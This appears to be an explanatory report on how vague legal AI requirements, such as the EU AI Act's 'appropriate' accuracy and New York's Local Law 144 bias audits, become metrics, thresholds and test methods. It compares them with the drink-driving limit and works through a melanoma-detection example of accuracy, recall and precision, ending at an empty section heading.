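# Turning legal requirements for AI safety into metrics and permitted ranges

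## What a law asks for and what a test can show

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly state their requirements in general terms. The AI Act, which the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024, requires some AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and their remaining risks to be "acceptable". An engineer cannot test a system against either word until someone chooses a quantity to measure, decides which values are good enough and settles how to measure it. Regulators want these choices made because they must show that a company broke the law before they can punish it, and companies want to know when a product is ready to sell. There is no settled view on how best to make these choices, and the EU, China, several US states and the AI developers have taken different approaches.

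Lawmakers faced the same problem long before AI. The alcohol limit for drivers is a familiar solution whose parts are easy to distinguish.

### The parts of a criterion

The Sentencing Council's *Drink driving* page gives the limit in England, Wales and Northern Ireland as 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood, or 107 milligrams per 100 millilitres of urine. The limit is meant to reduce death and injury on the road. Autocar reported in January 2026 that a sixth of road deaths in 2023 involved drink driving. Police cannot measure that harm in a driver they have just stopped, so they measure the concentration of alcohol in the driver's body. A defined quantity of this sort is a *metric*. The acceptable values, here anything up to 35 micrograms in breath, form the *permitted range*. The edge of the range is a *threshold*, as is any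 value that triggers a further duty when a system crosses it.

A numerical limit needs a measuring procedure. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance describes the breath-alcohol procedure for England and Wales. Police can screen a driver at the roadside with a device that a minister has approved. When a driver then gives two breath specimens as evidence, only the lower reading counts. The legal limit is 35 micrograms, but prosecutors do not bring the excess-alcohol charge when the reading is below 40. This margin keeps out of court many of the borderline cases that a small instrument error could decide. A driver over the limit can face six months in prison, a driving ban and an unlimited fine.

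A metric, a permitted range and a method of measurement together make a *criterion*. Lawmakers can change one part without changing the others. The *Road Traffic Act 1988* follows its three figures with "or such other proportion as may be prescribed by regulations", so a minister can change the limit without a new Act. Scotland did this in 2014, when the *Road Traffic Act 1988 (Prescribed Limit) (Scotland) Regulations 2014* cut the blood limit from 80 milligrams to 50. The *Consultation response* from Alcohol Change UK, a campaigning charity, argues for 20, on the ground that drivers between 20 and 50 have at least three times the risk of dying in a crash. All three limits use the same metric but reflect different judgments about how much risk to accept, which a breath test cannot settle.

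A criterion can be clear and still do little for its purpose, and making it stricter may not reduce the harm. In *Stricter drink-drive limits, enforcement and high-risk offenders*, the economists James and Francesconi report that road accidents in Scotland did not fall after the country lowered its drink-drive limit, and they stress enforcement.

### The wording of the AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The duty was delayed and now starts in December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according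 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page.

The word "accuracy" can mislead engineers here, because in machine learning it means the share of predictions that are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the Act uses the word more broadly, for how well a system does the job its designers built it for. A provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) may therefore meet the accuracy requirement with a metric that is not called accuracy.

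Article 9, on risk management, also requires testing, which must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose" (European Commission, *Article 9*). In *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Jonas Schuett (2023) interprets "metric" broadly to include benchmarks (shared sets of test tasks) and performance indicators. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on a probability, such as a maximum 2% chance that a system misses a real case. Schuett was writing about the draft Act, which had "preliminarily defined metrics", and took "preliminarily" as a sign that metrics that suit a system today might not suit it later. The final text has "prior" instead, which reads more like a requirement to choose metrics before testing. Under that reading, a provider cannot run the test first and then report whichever metric came out best.

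Next to the drink-driving limit, the two articles supply the beginning and the end of the structure and leave most of the middle open.

| Part | Drink-driving limit (England and Wales) | Accuracy under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death and injury on the road | Damage to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Metric | Alcohol in breath, blood or urine | The provider chooses |
| Permitted range | Up to 35 micrograms in 100 ml of breath, with equivalents for blood and urine | The provider chooses, within what is "appropriate" |
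| Measuring method | Lower of two breath readings, or analysis of blood or urine | The provider chooses, but must test before the system goes on the market |
| Consequence | Prison, fine, driving ban | Fine of up to €15 million |

AESIA (2025), the Spanish supervisor for AI, describes this division of labour in a non-binding guide. The provider chooses the metric and must relate it to the system's intended purpose and to the risks identified in the provider's own analysis. One of the guide's worked examples is a system that helps police detect false crime reports. The risk is that it labels a true report as false and the victim gets no proper help. The provider in the example chooses the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the system separates true reports from false ones. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance. The example does not give the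 value at which the system would be good enough to use on real victims' reports.

The law puts some limits on the provider's choice of metric and level. The level has to fit the intended purpose and the state of the art, and the provider must declare both metric and level in the instructions for use. Article 9 also requires that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who judges. In practice the provider judges first, and an authority may disagree later. Article 15 tells the Commission to "encourage" benchmarks and measurement methods, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, writing in April 2026, could not tell whether anyone was developing them. They also found no adopted standard, guideline or court decision on what "appropriate" means.

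### What the provider has to write down

Where the Act does not fix the numbers, it makes the provider explain them. The list is on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, and for a provider it is the most concrete part of the whole accuracy requirement. Applied to the false-report detector, the file would have to contain at least the following:

- what the developers designed the system to optimise for, and any trade-offs they made between the Act's requirements;
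- the test procedures, the test data and its main characteristics, and the metrics for accuracy, for robustness and for possible discrimination;
- test logs, and test reports with a date and the signature of the person responsible;
- the overall accuracy that the provider expects, and the accuracy for particular groups of people on whom police will use the system;
- an explanation of why these metrics are appropriate for this system;
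- a description of the risk management system;
- the official European standards that the provider followed or, failing those, a detailed account of what it did instead.

The duty to justify the metric matters because a high score can be misleading. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a skin-cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population without finding a single case. A provider who has to justify the choice of metric in writing should notice this problem before it affects a patient.

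The list requires the provider to justify the metric and state the level, but no item explicitly requires a reason why that level is high enough. The closest is the description of the risk management system, where the provider has to address acceptable risk. A provider could therefore justify at length its choice to measure the area under the curve, but say little about why 0.85 was sufficient.

The provider must finish the file before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Article 18 of the *EU AI Act* (2024), in AGORA's archive copy, also requires the provider to keep the file available to the authorities for ten years. The buyer sees the declared metrics and levels and the system's known limitations, but not the full case for choosing those metrics and levels.

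### What an evaluation is

The numbers in such a file come from evaluations. An AI evaluation is a test of how a system behaves. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) lists three things that whoever builds one has to fix: the inputs, the inference method (how the tester runs the system and collects its output) and the grading. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests. The tester writes 1,000 of them, sends each one under the same settings, and has people, a program or another AI model mark every reply as a refusal or not. If 940 replies are refusals, the score is 94%. That score depends on the set-up as well as the chatbot, and El Filali and Bedar note that details as small as the spacing of a prompt can shift results considerably. With an agent, a system that works through many steps and uses software tools, the inputs also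 include the tools and the state of the computer at the start, and a single success is very weak evidence because the next run may fail.

The 94% is evidence about those 1,000 requests under those settings. It does not establish whether the public's requests resemble the tester's, or whether 94% is enough. El Filali and Bedar distinguish evaluation from risk assessment. In a risk assessment, an organisation works out which harms are possible, how likely and severe they are, and what it is willing to accept. An evaluation then checks how often the failures actually happen. The permitted range has to come from the risk assessment, since more test runs make the score more precise but do not determine what score is acceptable.

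### Who does what

Five kinds of actor are involved in setting a legal requirement and testing a system against it. The *legislator*, in the EU the Parliament and the Council, writes the law. *Regulators* apply it. For high-risk systems, these are mainly national market surveillance authorities, which can demand the provider's file and impose fines. A *standards body* writes technical standards, which set out methods or requirements in detail. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN-CENELEC, a pair of European organisations, to do this. The *provider* builds and tests the system and is responsible for the result. An *auditor* checks the provider's work from outside; the Act calls an officially designated auditor a "notified body". Most providers of high-risk systems may assess themselves without an auditor. In Schuett's reading, a provider may also pay an outside firm to run its tests, so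 long as the provider stays responsible.

The phrase "appropriate level of accuracy" shows how a requirement passes from lawmakers to providers. Parliament and Council adopted the phrase. The Commission then told CEN-CENELEC how it interpreted "accuracy" and asked for a standard on how to select, measure and validate the metrics. Once the EU has officially recognised such a standard, providers who follow it are legally presumed to comply. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to cover procedure and leave the hard value judgements to providers. The provider picks a number, tests against it and signs the report, and a market surveillance authority may ask to see the reasoning after the sale. With each handover, the requirement becomes more exact and is defined by people further removed from elected lawmakers.

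### Exact rules and changing technology

Legislators could write numerical limits into the law itself, as they do for alcohol. China has gone some way in that direction with a technical standard for generative AI that contains numerical pass marks. A more exact criterion is easier to apply, but it may stop fitting the technology sooner.

British traffic law has examples of both sides of this trade-off. The alcohol limit is a *rule*, meaning that lawmakers settled its content in advance, so a prosecutor needs a valid reading but does not have to prove that the driver was impaired. The offence of driving while "unfit through drink or drugs" works as a *principle*, a goal whose content the court works out case by case. Proving unfitness takes more effort, and the evidence may include a police officer's observations of how the driver managed physical tasks. But the vaguer offence covers more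 cases. Drug-driving law sets numerical limits only for listed drugs, so a driver impaired by an unlisted substance has not broken one. Under Crown Prosecution Service guidance, that case is handled as an "unfit" offence.

The alcohol limit of 80 milligrams dates from 1967. The government is now consulting on a lower figure, but nobody proposes to measure something else, because alcohol still affects a driver's body in the same way. Tests of AI, by contrast, can stop being useful as models improve. El Filali and Bedar describe how MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that was once the leading test of a model's professional knowledge, could no longer tell the best models apart once they could all answer nearly everything. A law that had set a pass mark on MMLU would still be in force, but the mark would no longer separate those models. El Filali and Bedar think regulators are reluctant to prescribe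 methods because they recognise that detailed rules would be "fragile and quickly obsolete".

General wording avoids that problem but makes compliance harder to judge. Two providers of near-identical products can settle on different levels and both call them appropriate. An authority that disagrees has to win an argument, whereas a traffic officer only has to read a display. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues fear that many providers will fall back on the superficial model comparisons customary in machine learning research.

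Turning a legal term like "appropriate" into a pass or a fail therefore requires deciding how precise the requirement should be, what to measure, what level to accept and which test will produce the score. It also requires a way to check whether a passing score is a reliable guide to what the system will do in use. Someone, whether a standards body or the developers themselves, must set the numbers that the law doesn't specify, and someone must notice when those numbers are out of date and revise them.

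## Deciding how precise the rule should be

### Who wants a number

Regulators have practical reasons to prefer a number to a word such as "appropriate". Checking a number is mostly mechanical, so staff without deep technical knowledge can do it, and they can use the number to compare companies. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists easier verification and cheaper enforcement among the main advantages of rules.

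A number is also easier to defend in court. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) cites two Oregon cases in which agencies lost because their wording was too vague. A judge barred the state liquor board from refusing any more licences until it wrote rules explaining its "public interest" test. The state's dental board could not revoke a dentist's licence for "unprofessional conduct", because the statute did not define the term and no rule forbade what the dentist had done. Throughout the first half of the 1970s, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, urged agencies including the Securities and Exchange Commission, the immigration service, the Parole Commission and the banking regulators to adopt clearer rules.

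In all these examples, though, courts and overseers outside the agency demanded precise rules because the agency had kept its discretion. AI regulators have mostly kept theirs too. El Filali and Bedar point to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose voluntary framework calls for documented metrics and test sets but does not specify what result would be sufficient. The US Food and Drug Administration likewise ties its assessment of AI evidence to the context of use and sets no fixed performance threshold. Numbers make a regulator's decisions easier and safer to defend, but they leave the regulator less discretion.

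Numerical limits appeal to companies because lawyers know before launch whether the product is legal, managers can budget for the tests, and engineers have a target. After an accident, the company can show that it met the limit in force, which helps its defence even where it does not end the case. Schuett and colleagues add that legal certainty can encourage longer-term investment.

Companies' actual requests have been more mixed. The best-documented case is New York City's Local Law 144, a 2021 law on automated hiring tools. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), summarising an earlier study by Groves and colleagues, reports that industry lobbying over the detailed rules shaped the definition of which tools the law covers and helped to keep disability, age and pregnancy out of the required tests. The auditors who carry out those tests worried instead that loose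 wording would let bad actors cherry-pick their data. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies working on frontier AI promised to adopt the kind of safety policy in which each developer sets its own thresholds.

A company has reason to support a numerical limit it already meets and oppose one it might miss. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that watches what companies do, infers their compliance costs and then sets the requirement. In the model, a company that is large relative to its market adjusts its behaviour to influence the requirement, which it cannot do if the rule is already fixed. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so regulators who learn from industry practice should expect some of that practice to be intended to influence the rules.

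### When a rule pays for itself

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between a rule and a principle (a "standard", in the usual term of legal scholarship) as a question of who works out what the law requires, and when. If the law requires hiring tools to be "acceptable", someone has to decide what that means. Under a rule, the authority does so once, before anyone acts. Under a principle, each company does so when it designs or buys a product, and a regulator or court does so again when it judges the result. A rule therefore takes more work to write but less to apply each time, so the case for a rule is stronger the more often the question comes up. Companies are also more likely to do what a rule requires when they can easily find out what that is.

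An invented example shows the arithmetic. A regulator is thinking of replacing "acceptable error rate" with a figure. Research, consultation and drafting would cost $2 million more than leaving the principle alone, and the figure would save $20,000 of lawyers' and experts' time per case. The rule pays for itself after 100 cases. More generally, it is worth writing if

*saving per case × cases per year × years of useful life > extra cost of writing*

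A "case" here includes every decision a company makes about how to comply, so there are far more cases than prosecutions. A law on hiring tools might produce 1,000 cases a year and recover its cost in about five weeks. A rule for the most advanced AI models, with perhaps 20 releases a year across the whole industry, would take five years to recover its cost.

The figure may not fit the technology for five years. If it stops fitting after two, it will have covered 40 cases and saved $800,000, leaving the regulator $1.2 million behind. Revision may still be worthwhile, because much of the research and drafting carries over. An update that costs $500,000 and lasts another two years would save $800,000, a net gain of $300,000. Four such updates would recover the original loss. The cost of changing a rule therefore matters as much as how long each version lasts.

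An outdated rule can also do damage. Suppose that in one case out of 20 the old figure lets through a harmful system that a case-by-case review would have stopped, and that each such mistake costs $500,000. The average loss is then $25,000 per case, compared with the $20,000 saved, so each further case adds a net loss of $5,000. When harms are severe, mistakes will usually cost more than the rule saves in legal fees. The same comparison can favour the rule if case-by-case review leads to more mistakes than applying the figure.

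New York City's experience gives some idea of how much drafting even a simple metric can require. The central metric in the city's rule for Local Law 144 is one fraction divided by another. According to CIO Dive, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed the rule in September 2022, held a hearing in November, issued a revised version in December and held a second hearing in January before settling the final text. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but the department's *DCWP AEDT FAQ* gives 5 July as the start of enforcement.

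### What "precise" means

Kaplow separates when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. A rule can be a single number or a hundred pages of tables, and a principle can name one consideration or twenty. Diver splits precision into three qualities. A rule is *transparent* if its words have a well-defined meaning that everyone in the field accepts. It is *accessible* if people can apply it to a real situation without much effort. It is *congruent* if following it produces the behaviour the rulemaker wanted.

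Diver's example is the retirement of airline pilots. The goal is that pilots should stop flying once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Diver compares three ways to write this down:

- No one may fly after their sixtieth birthday. Anyone can apply this rule, but it grounds many healthy pilots and may keep some unfit ones in the air.
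- No one may fly who poses an "unreasonable risk of an accident". The wording is close to the goal, but two examiners could reach different verdicts on the same pilot.
- No one may fly whose age, eyesight, blood pressure, experience and other measurements fall in certain combinations, which the rule sets out in tables. This may be objective and accurate, but it is laborious to use.

Fixing a problem in one version of the rule tends to create another problem. An exception for "reasonably healthy" sixty-year-olds makes the rule vague again, and a list of factors to consider helps little unless the rule also gives their weights.

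The same three options exist for a chatbot. A regulator could require it to refuse 95% of the requests on a published list, forbid it to pose an unreasonable risk, or set separate pass marks for every harm, language and age group. Diver also describes an experiment for testing a rule's wording, in which the rulemaker asks a sample of the intended readers to apply the rule to hypothetical cases. Agreement among the readers indicates transparency, agreement with the rulemaker's own answers indicates congruence, and the time they take indicates accessibility. Diver regards these measures as expensive proxies, but a trial with a few dozen engineers would cost little compared with drafting an AI criterion that will bind thousands of companies.

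Poor congruence does most harm when a company can exploit it. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a stark example of gaming a rule. Volkswagen's diesel cars met the limits in the official test because their software detected the test and reduced emissions only during it. The limits were transparent and easy to apply, but the cars polluted far more on the road.

Principles leave fewer loopholes of this kind, because a company cannot satisfy them by meeting the letter of a test. Schuett and colleagues take an example from the legal scholar Julia Black, who has written on principle-based regulation in British finance. A financial firm there must show that fair treatment of customers is central to its business model. No number defines "fair", so the firm must work out what fairness requires of its own products and be ready to explain its answer. But principles also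 make it harder to establish who is responsible if customers suffer anyway. The firm can say that it interpreted the principle in good faith, and the regulator can say that interpretation was the firm's job. A cautious firm may also do more than necessary, while a bolder competitor does too little.

### Two numbers, not one

A law can fix either the metric or the permitted range without fixing the other, though people arguing about "numerical rules" often treat precision as a single scale.

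| | Law fixes the range | Law leaves the range open |
|---|---|---|
| **Law fixes the metric** | Drink-driving limit; China's standard for generative AI | Local Law 144 |
| **Law leaves the metric open** | Invented example: a hiring tool must make "no more errors than a trained recruiter" | "Appropriate" accuracy in the EU's AI Act |

People often use wording like that in the invented example. It sets the required level at human performance but leaves the provider to decide which errors count. A provider could count the good candidates the tool rejected, the poor ones it accepted, or both, and the tool might make fewer errors of one kind than the recruiter but more of the other.

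Fixing only the metric is useful because legislators can often agree on what to count long before they agree on how much to allow. In the meantime, a common metric gives the public comparable figures. A later law can then add a range based on real data.

Precision also matters in a law's *trigger*, the condition that decides whom the law covers. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models combine an exact trigger with loose requirements. The Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training to identify models with "systemic risk", then requires their developers to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art". Schuett and colleagues warn that computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is only a proxy for risk, so they see such thresholds as a first filter. Local Law 144 instead combines a vague trigger with an exact metric.

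### New York's experiment with a metric and no pass mark

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores or selects candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The central metric is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for women. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.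 The auditor also repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex.

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum for it. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 therefore complies, while one that publishes nothing does not, even if its tool is perfectly fair. The law could have used the threshold from the well-known *four-fifths rule*, under which US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The federal employment regulator calls this "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal test for discrimination.

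Researchers soon found that few employers had published audit reports. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, found only 13 distinct reports. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and collected 44 reports, which covered 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. The law does not cover all such software, so the gap does not measure how many companies are breaking it. When an employer has posted no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or has concluded that the law does not apply. Wright and colleagues named this uncertainty "null compliance".

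The vague trigger makes it easy for an employer to conclude that the law does not cover it. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*, a law firm's briefing, explains that the duties apply only when the tool plays a predominant role in the decision. An employer whose human managers play that role can correctly say that it is not covered. "Predominant" has no numerical definition, and the employer is the first to judge whether its own tool meets the standard.

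The published audits also show that a metric depends heavily on how it is measured. The law allows test data when an employer has too little real data, but does not specify what that data should look like. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which reveals nothing about the tool. Others pooled data from many employers, so a company could post an audit containing little or none of its own hiring data. Using the median to audit scoring tools is also a problem, because an employer that interviews only the top 5% of candidates can report equal rates at the median even if one group almost never reaches the top.

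The law divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no impact ratio should exceed 1. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could be used for comparison. The law also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so many audits gave no ratio for Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants.

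Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could shift the results by assigning all the unknown applicants to one group and holding the other groups' rates constant. In the worked example, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 150, or about 0.27, and their impact ratio about 0.53. If the tool advanced them all, the rate would be 90 / 150 = 0.6 and the ratio 1.2. The true ratio behind the published 0.8 could therefore be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. With this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The assumption is deliberately extreme, and the share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues spread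 the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

How well the tools performed depends on whether one counts ratios or audits. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger sample, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Both findings can be true because an audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%. A legislator adding a pass mark would have to decide whether every ratio must reach it. If so, a tool with thirty ratios would be more likely to fail by chance than a tool with three.

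Where the law set no pass mark, some auditors supplied their own. One audit dashboard marked results green, yellow or red, and showed only green for a tool that the auditor had checked entirely on test data. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic details were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. If a law doesn't set the permitted range, an auditor paid by the employer or vendor may set it instead.

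The New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, then audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective", with poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that among 32 companies, the city department had found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 potential ones. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled most where employers did not disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most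 of the recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

This record weakens the claim that a defined metric makes a law easy to enforce. Dividing one selection rate by another takes seconds. The hard part was finding out which employers used a covered tool and whether their data were meaningful, and Local Law 144 gave the department little help with either. Job applicants would have learned more from a pass mark of 0.8 than they do from a bare ratio. But a pass mark would also have given employers with low ratios a reason to declare their tools out of scope or to look for data that produced a higher ratio. New York would have to tighten its test for which tools are covered, along with its data requirements, before a pass mark could do much good.

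### Principles first, rules later

The most advanced AI models pose a harder problem than hiring software because there is less agreement on what to measure. Schuett and colleagues propose that governments start with principles for these models and add rules as knowledge improves. A law would first require developers to reduce risks "to an acceptable level". Regulators and outside experts would closely watch how developers interpret that duty and could correct them. For example, before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Governments would also urgently hire and train people who can judge such documents.

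Under the proposal, a lawmaker decides how specific each requirement should be by asking how well experts understand the risk, whether it is clear which behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether the companies' interests match the public's. The lawmaker then asks who should fill in the details, since a legislature, a regulator and a standards body differ in expertise, in independence from industry and in how quickly they can revise a text. Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices from a British government paper. They find that a law could already specify which information developers must report about their models. For now, they would let developers set capability thresholds, the levels of model ability that call for extra safeguards, with oversight from a regulator.

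US nuclear regulators moved in the other direction. They began with detailed rules and turned towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and plant operators had found them burdensome. But early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did because the military had developed the technology, whereas most AI expertise is inside the companies.

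The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach may be better if some of them are wrong.

| Assumption | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Experts understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast | Flexible duties and wide discretion for regulators |
| Many safety practices are still new | Not prescribing methods that may not work |
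| Developers are best placed to invent better practices | Letting developers choose their methods |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Close oversight |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Making developers work out what is adequate |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Review of the developer's choices |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Tolerating vague wording |

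Events since 2024 mostly support the first two. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents can now take several steps and change an outside system before anyone reviews the result, and that existing policies often do not address who should monitor such agents or step in. A detailed rule written in 2023 about chatbot answers would have missed much of this. Testing methods are also unsettled. Benchmarks now stop being useful within months, and El Filali and Bedar consider one already obsolete if the best model scores 80% at launch. However, China's numerical standard for generative AI shows that a government can write a detailed test for some harms without waiting for methods to settle.

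The assumption about incentives seems sound, but it supports precise rules less strongly than it appears to. A company that would interpret a principle in its own favour may also game a rule, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. Developers are also probably still best placed to devise new safety methods, because they have the models, researchers and money.

New York's record supports the view that regulators lack expertise and information, at least in one city department whose main job is consumer and worker protection. It also casts doubt on the hope that regulators will be good at judging company practices. The department had to check whether employers had posted a document with certain figures in it, and it missed most of the potential problems. Judging whether a 200-page safety case is convincing is far harder. A specialist regulator might do much better, especially with a handful of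 developers whose names it already knows. But passing a principle is easier than hiring people who can oversee it, and a government that passes the principle now and postpones the hiring leaves developers to judge themselves in the meantime.

The last assumption has weakened most. Schuett and colleagues were thinking of a few companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with millions of customers and the resources to handle unclear law. Prabhakar and colleagues report that by mid-2026 the leading Chinese systems were about three to eight months behind the strongest closed US models, and that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba were working near the frontier. Some of these companies are much smaller than Google. As more developers come under the same law, writing a precise rule becomes more worthwhile because it applies to more cases, and more of the companies that must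 comply will lack the lawyers to argue about what "acceptable" means.

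## Choosing what to measure

Turning a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" into a metric takes three steps: naming the harm the law is meant to prevent, finding the property of the system that affects how likely that harm is, and choosing a quantity that tracks that property. Developers are often tempted to start with the quantity, because standard software calculates a dozen metrics at once and the familiar one is easy to report.

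Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues work through these choices for a melanoma detection program, which uses a photograph of a mole to decide whether the person should see a dermatologist. If the program misses a cancerous mole, the patient may go untreated and die. If it flags a harmless one, a healthy person waits anxiously for an unnecessary examination, which also takes up a specialist's time. Both harms depend on how well the program distinguishes cancerous moles from harmless ones among the people who will use it. Several metrics measure this, and they can rank the same programs differently.

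### Three programs and 100,000 people

Suppose 100,000 people use such a program and 200 of them have melanoma. Program A always answers "no melanoma". Program B finds 95% of the cancers and clears 90% of the healthy people. Program C has a higher threshold for reporting melanoma, so it finds only 70% of the cancers but clears 99% of the healthy people.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 0 | 190 | 140 |
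| Cancers missed | 200 | 10 | 60 |
| Healthy people flagged | 0 | 9,980 | 998 |
| Healthy people cleared | 99,800 | 89,820 | 98,802 |
| **Accuracy** | 99.8% | 90.0% | 98.9% |
| **Recall** | 0% | 95% | 70% |
| **Precision** | undefined | 1.9% | 12.3% |

*Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are correct. For B, it is (190 + 89,820) / 100,000, or about 90%. *Recall* is the share of actual cancers that the program finds. For B, it is 190 / 200, or 95%. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who have cancer. B flags 190 + 9,980 = 10,170 people, so its precision is 190 / 10,170, or about 2%.

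Ranked by accuracy, the useless program comes first and the one that finds the most cancers comes last, because healthy people outnumber patients by 499 to 1. B's precision is also low, but that isn't necessarily a reason to reject it. A dermatologist who examined everyone B flagged would find one melanoma for every 54 people, compared with one in 500 without the program. Whether that is worth the appointments depends on how many dermatologists there are and what else they could be doing.

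Accuracy also gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight. One way to weigh them differently is to multiply each missed cancer by a factor *U*, the number of false alarms that would be equally bad:

*total harm = false alarms + U × missed cancers*

This gives 200*U* for A, 9,980 + 10*U* for B and 998 + 60*U* for C. A does the least harm if *U* is below about 7, C if it is between about 7 and 180, and B if it is above that. People who agree on every number in the table can therefore still disagree about which program to choose. Someone who thinks missing a melanoma is as bad as 50 unnecessary examinations should choose C, and someone who puts the figure at 500 should choose B.

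No test can determine *U*. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even assuming a valid *U* exists is ethically controversial, since it puts a patient's death on the same scale as the efficiency of a health service. The objection is serious, but a developer who compares programs by accuracy alone has in effect set *U* to 1. An official reading a technical file could ask how many false alarms the provider would accept to avoid one missed case. The same question applies to fraud detection and the prediction of reoffending, which also involve rare events and two kinds of error that do unequal harm.

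### Several metrics or one

Providers often merge metrics into a single score, which makes it easier to compare products and set a threshold. The *F1 score* combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). It is about 0.04 for B and 0.21 for C, so C ranks well above B. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of cancers found and the share of healthy people cleared. It is 92.5% for B, 84.5% for C and 50% for A, so B ranks first. Both scores are standard, and a provider could defend either in writing.

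A more general version of the F1 score has a setting, β, that lets the developer give recall more weight. With β = 2, which is meant to favour recall, C still scores 0.36 and B 0.09, and B does not score higher than C until β reaches about 11. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the effect of β is not linear, so even a developer who knows how much more recall matters will struggle to choose a value that reflects that judgement. An outsider will find it even harder to infer the judgement from the score.

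The area under the ROC curve, the metric in the Spanish regulator's example of a detector for false crime reports, also leaves out the effect of the chosen cut-off. Many programs give each case a score and flag every case above a cut-off. B and C could be the same program with two different cut-offs. The area would then be the same for both, and above 0.9, because it describes the scores across all possible cut-offs. A police force told only the area would not know how many true reports the detector would label false.

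Reporting the metrics separately avoids these problems, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it serves the AI Act's documentation duties better. The provider still weighs errors against each other when it sets a threshold for each metric, since it can be stricter about one than another, but the buyer can see what it has chosen. A hospital with a long waiting list and one with spare appointments could reach different decisions from the same recall and precision, which a single merged score would not allow. A weighted sum is a reasonable compromise if the provider publishes the weights.

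### The people in the test

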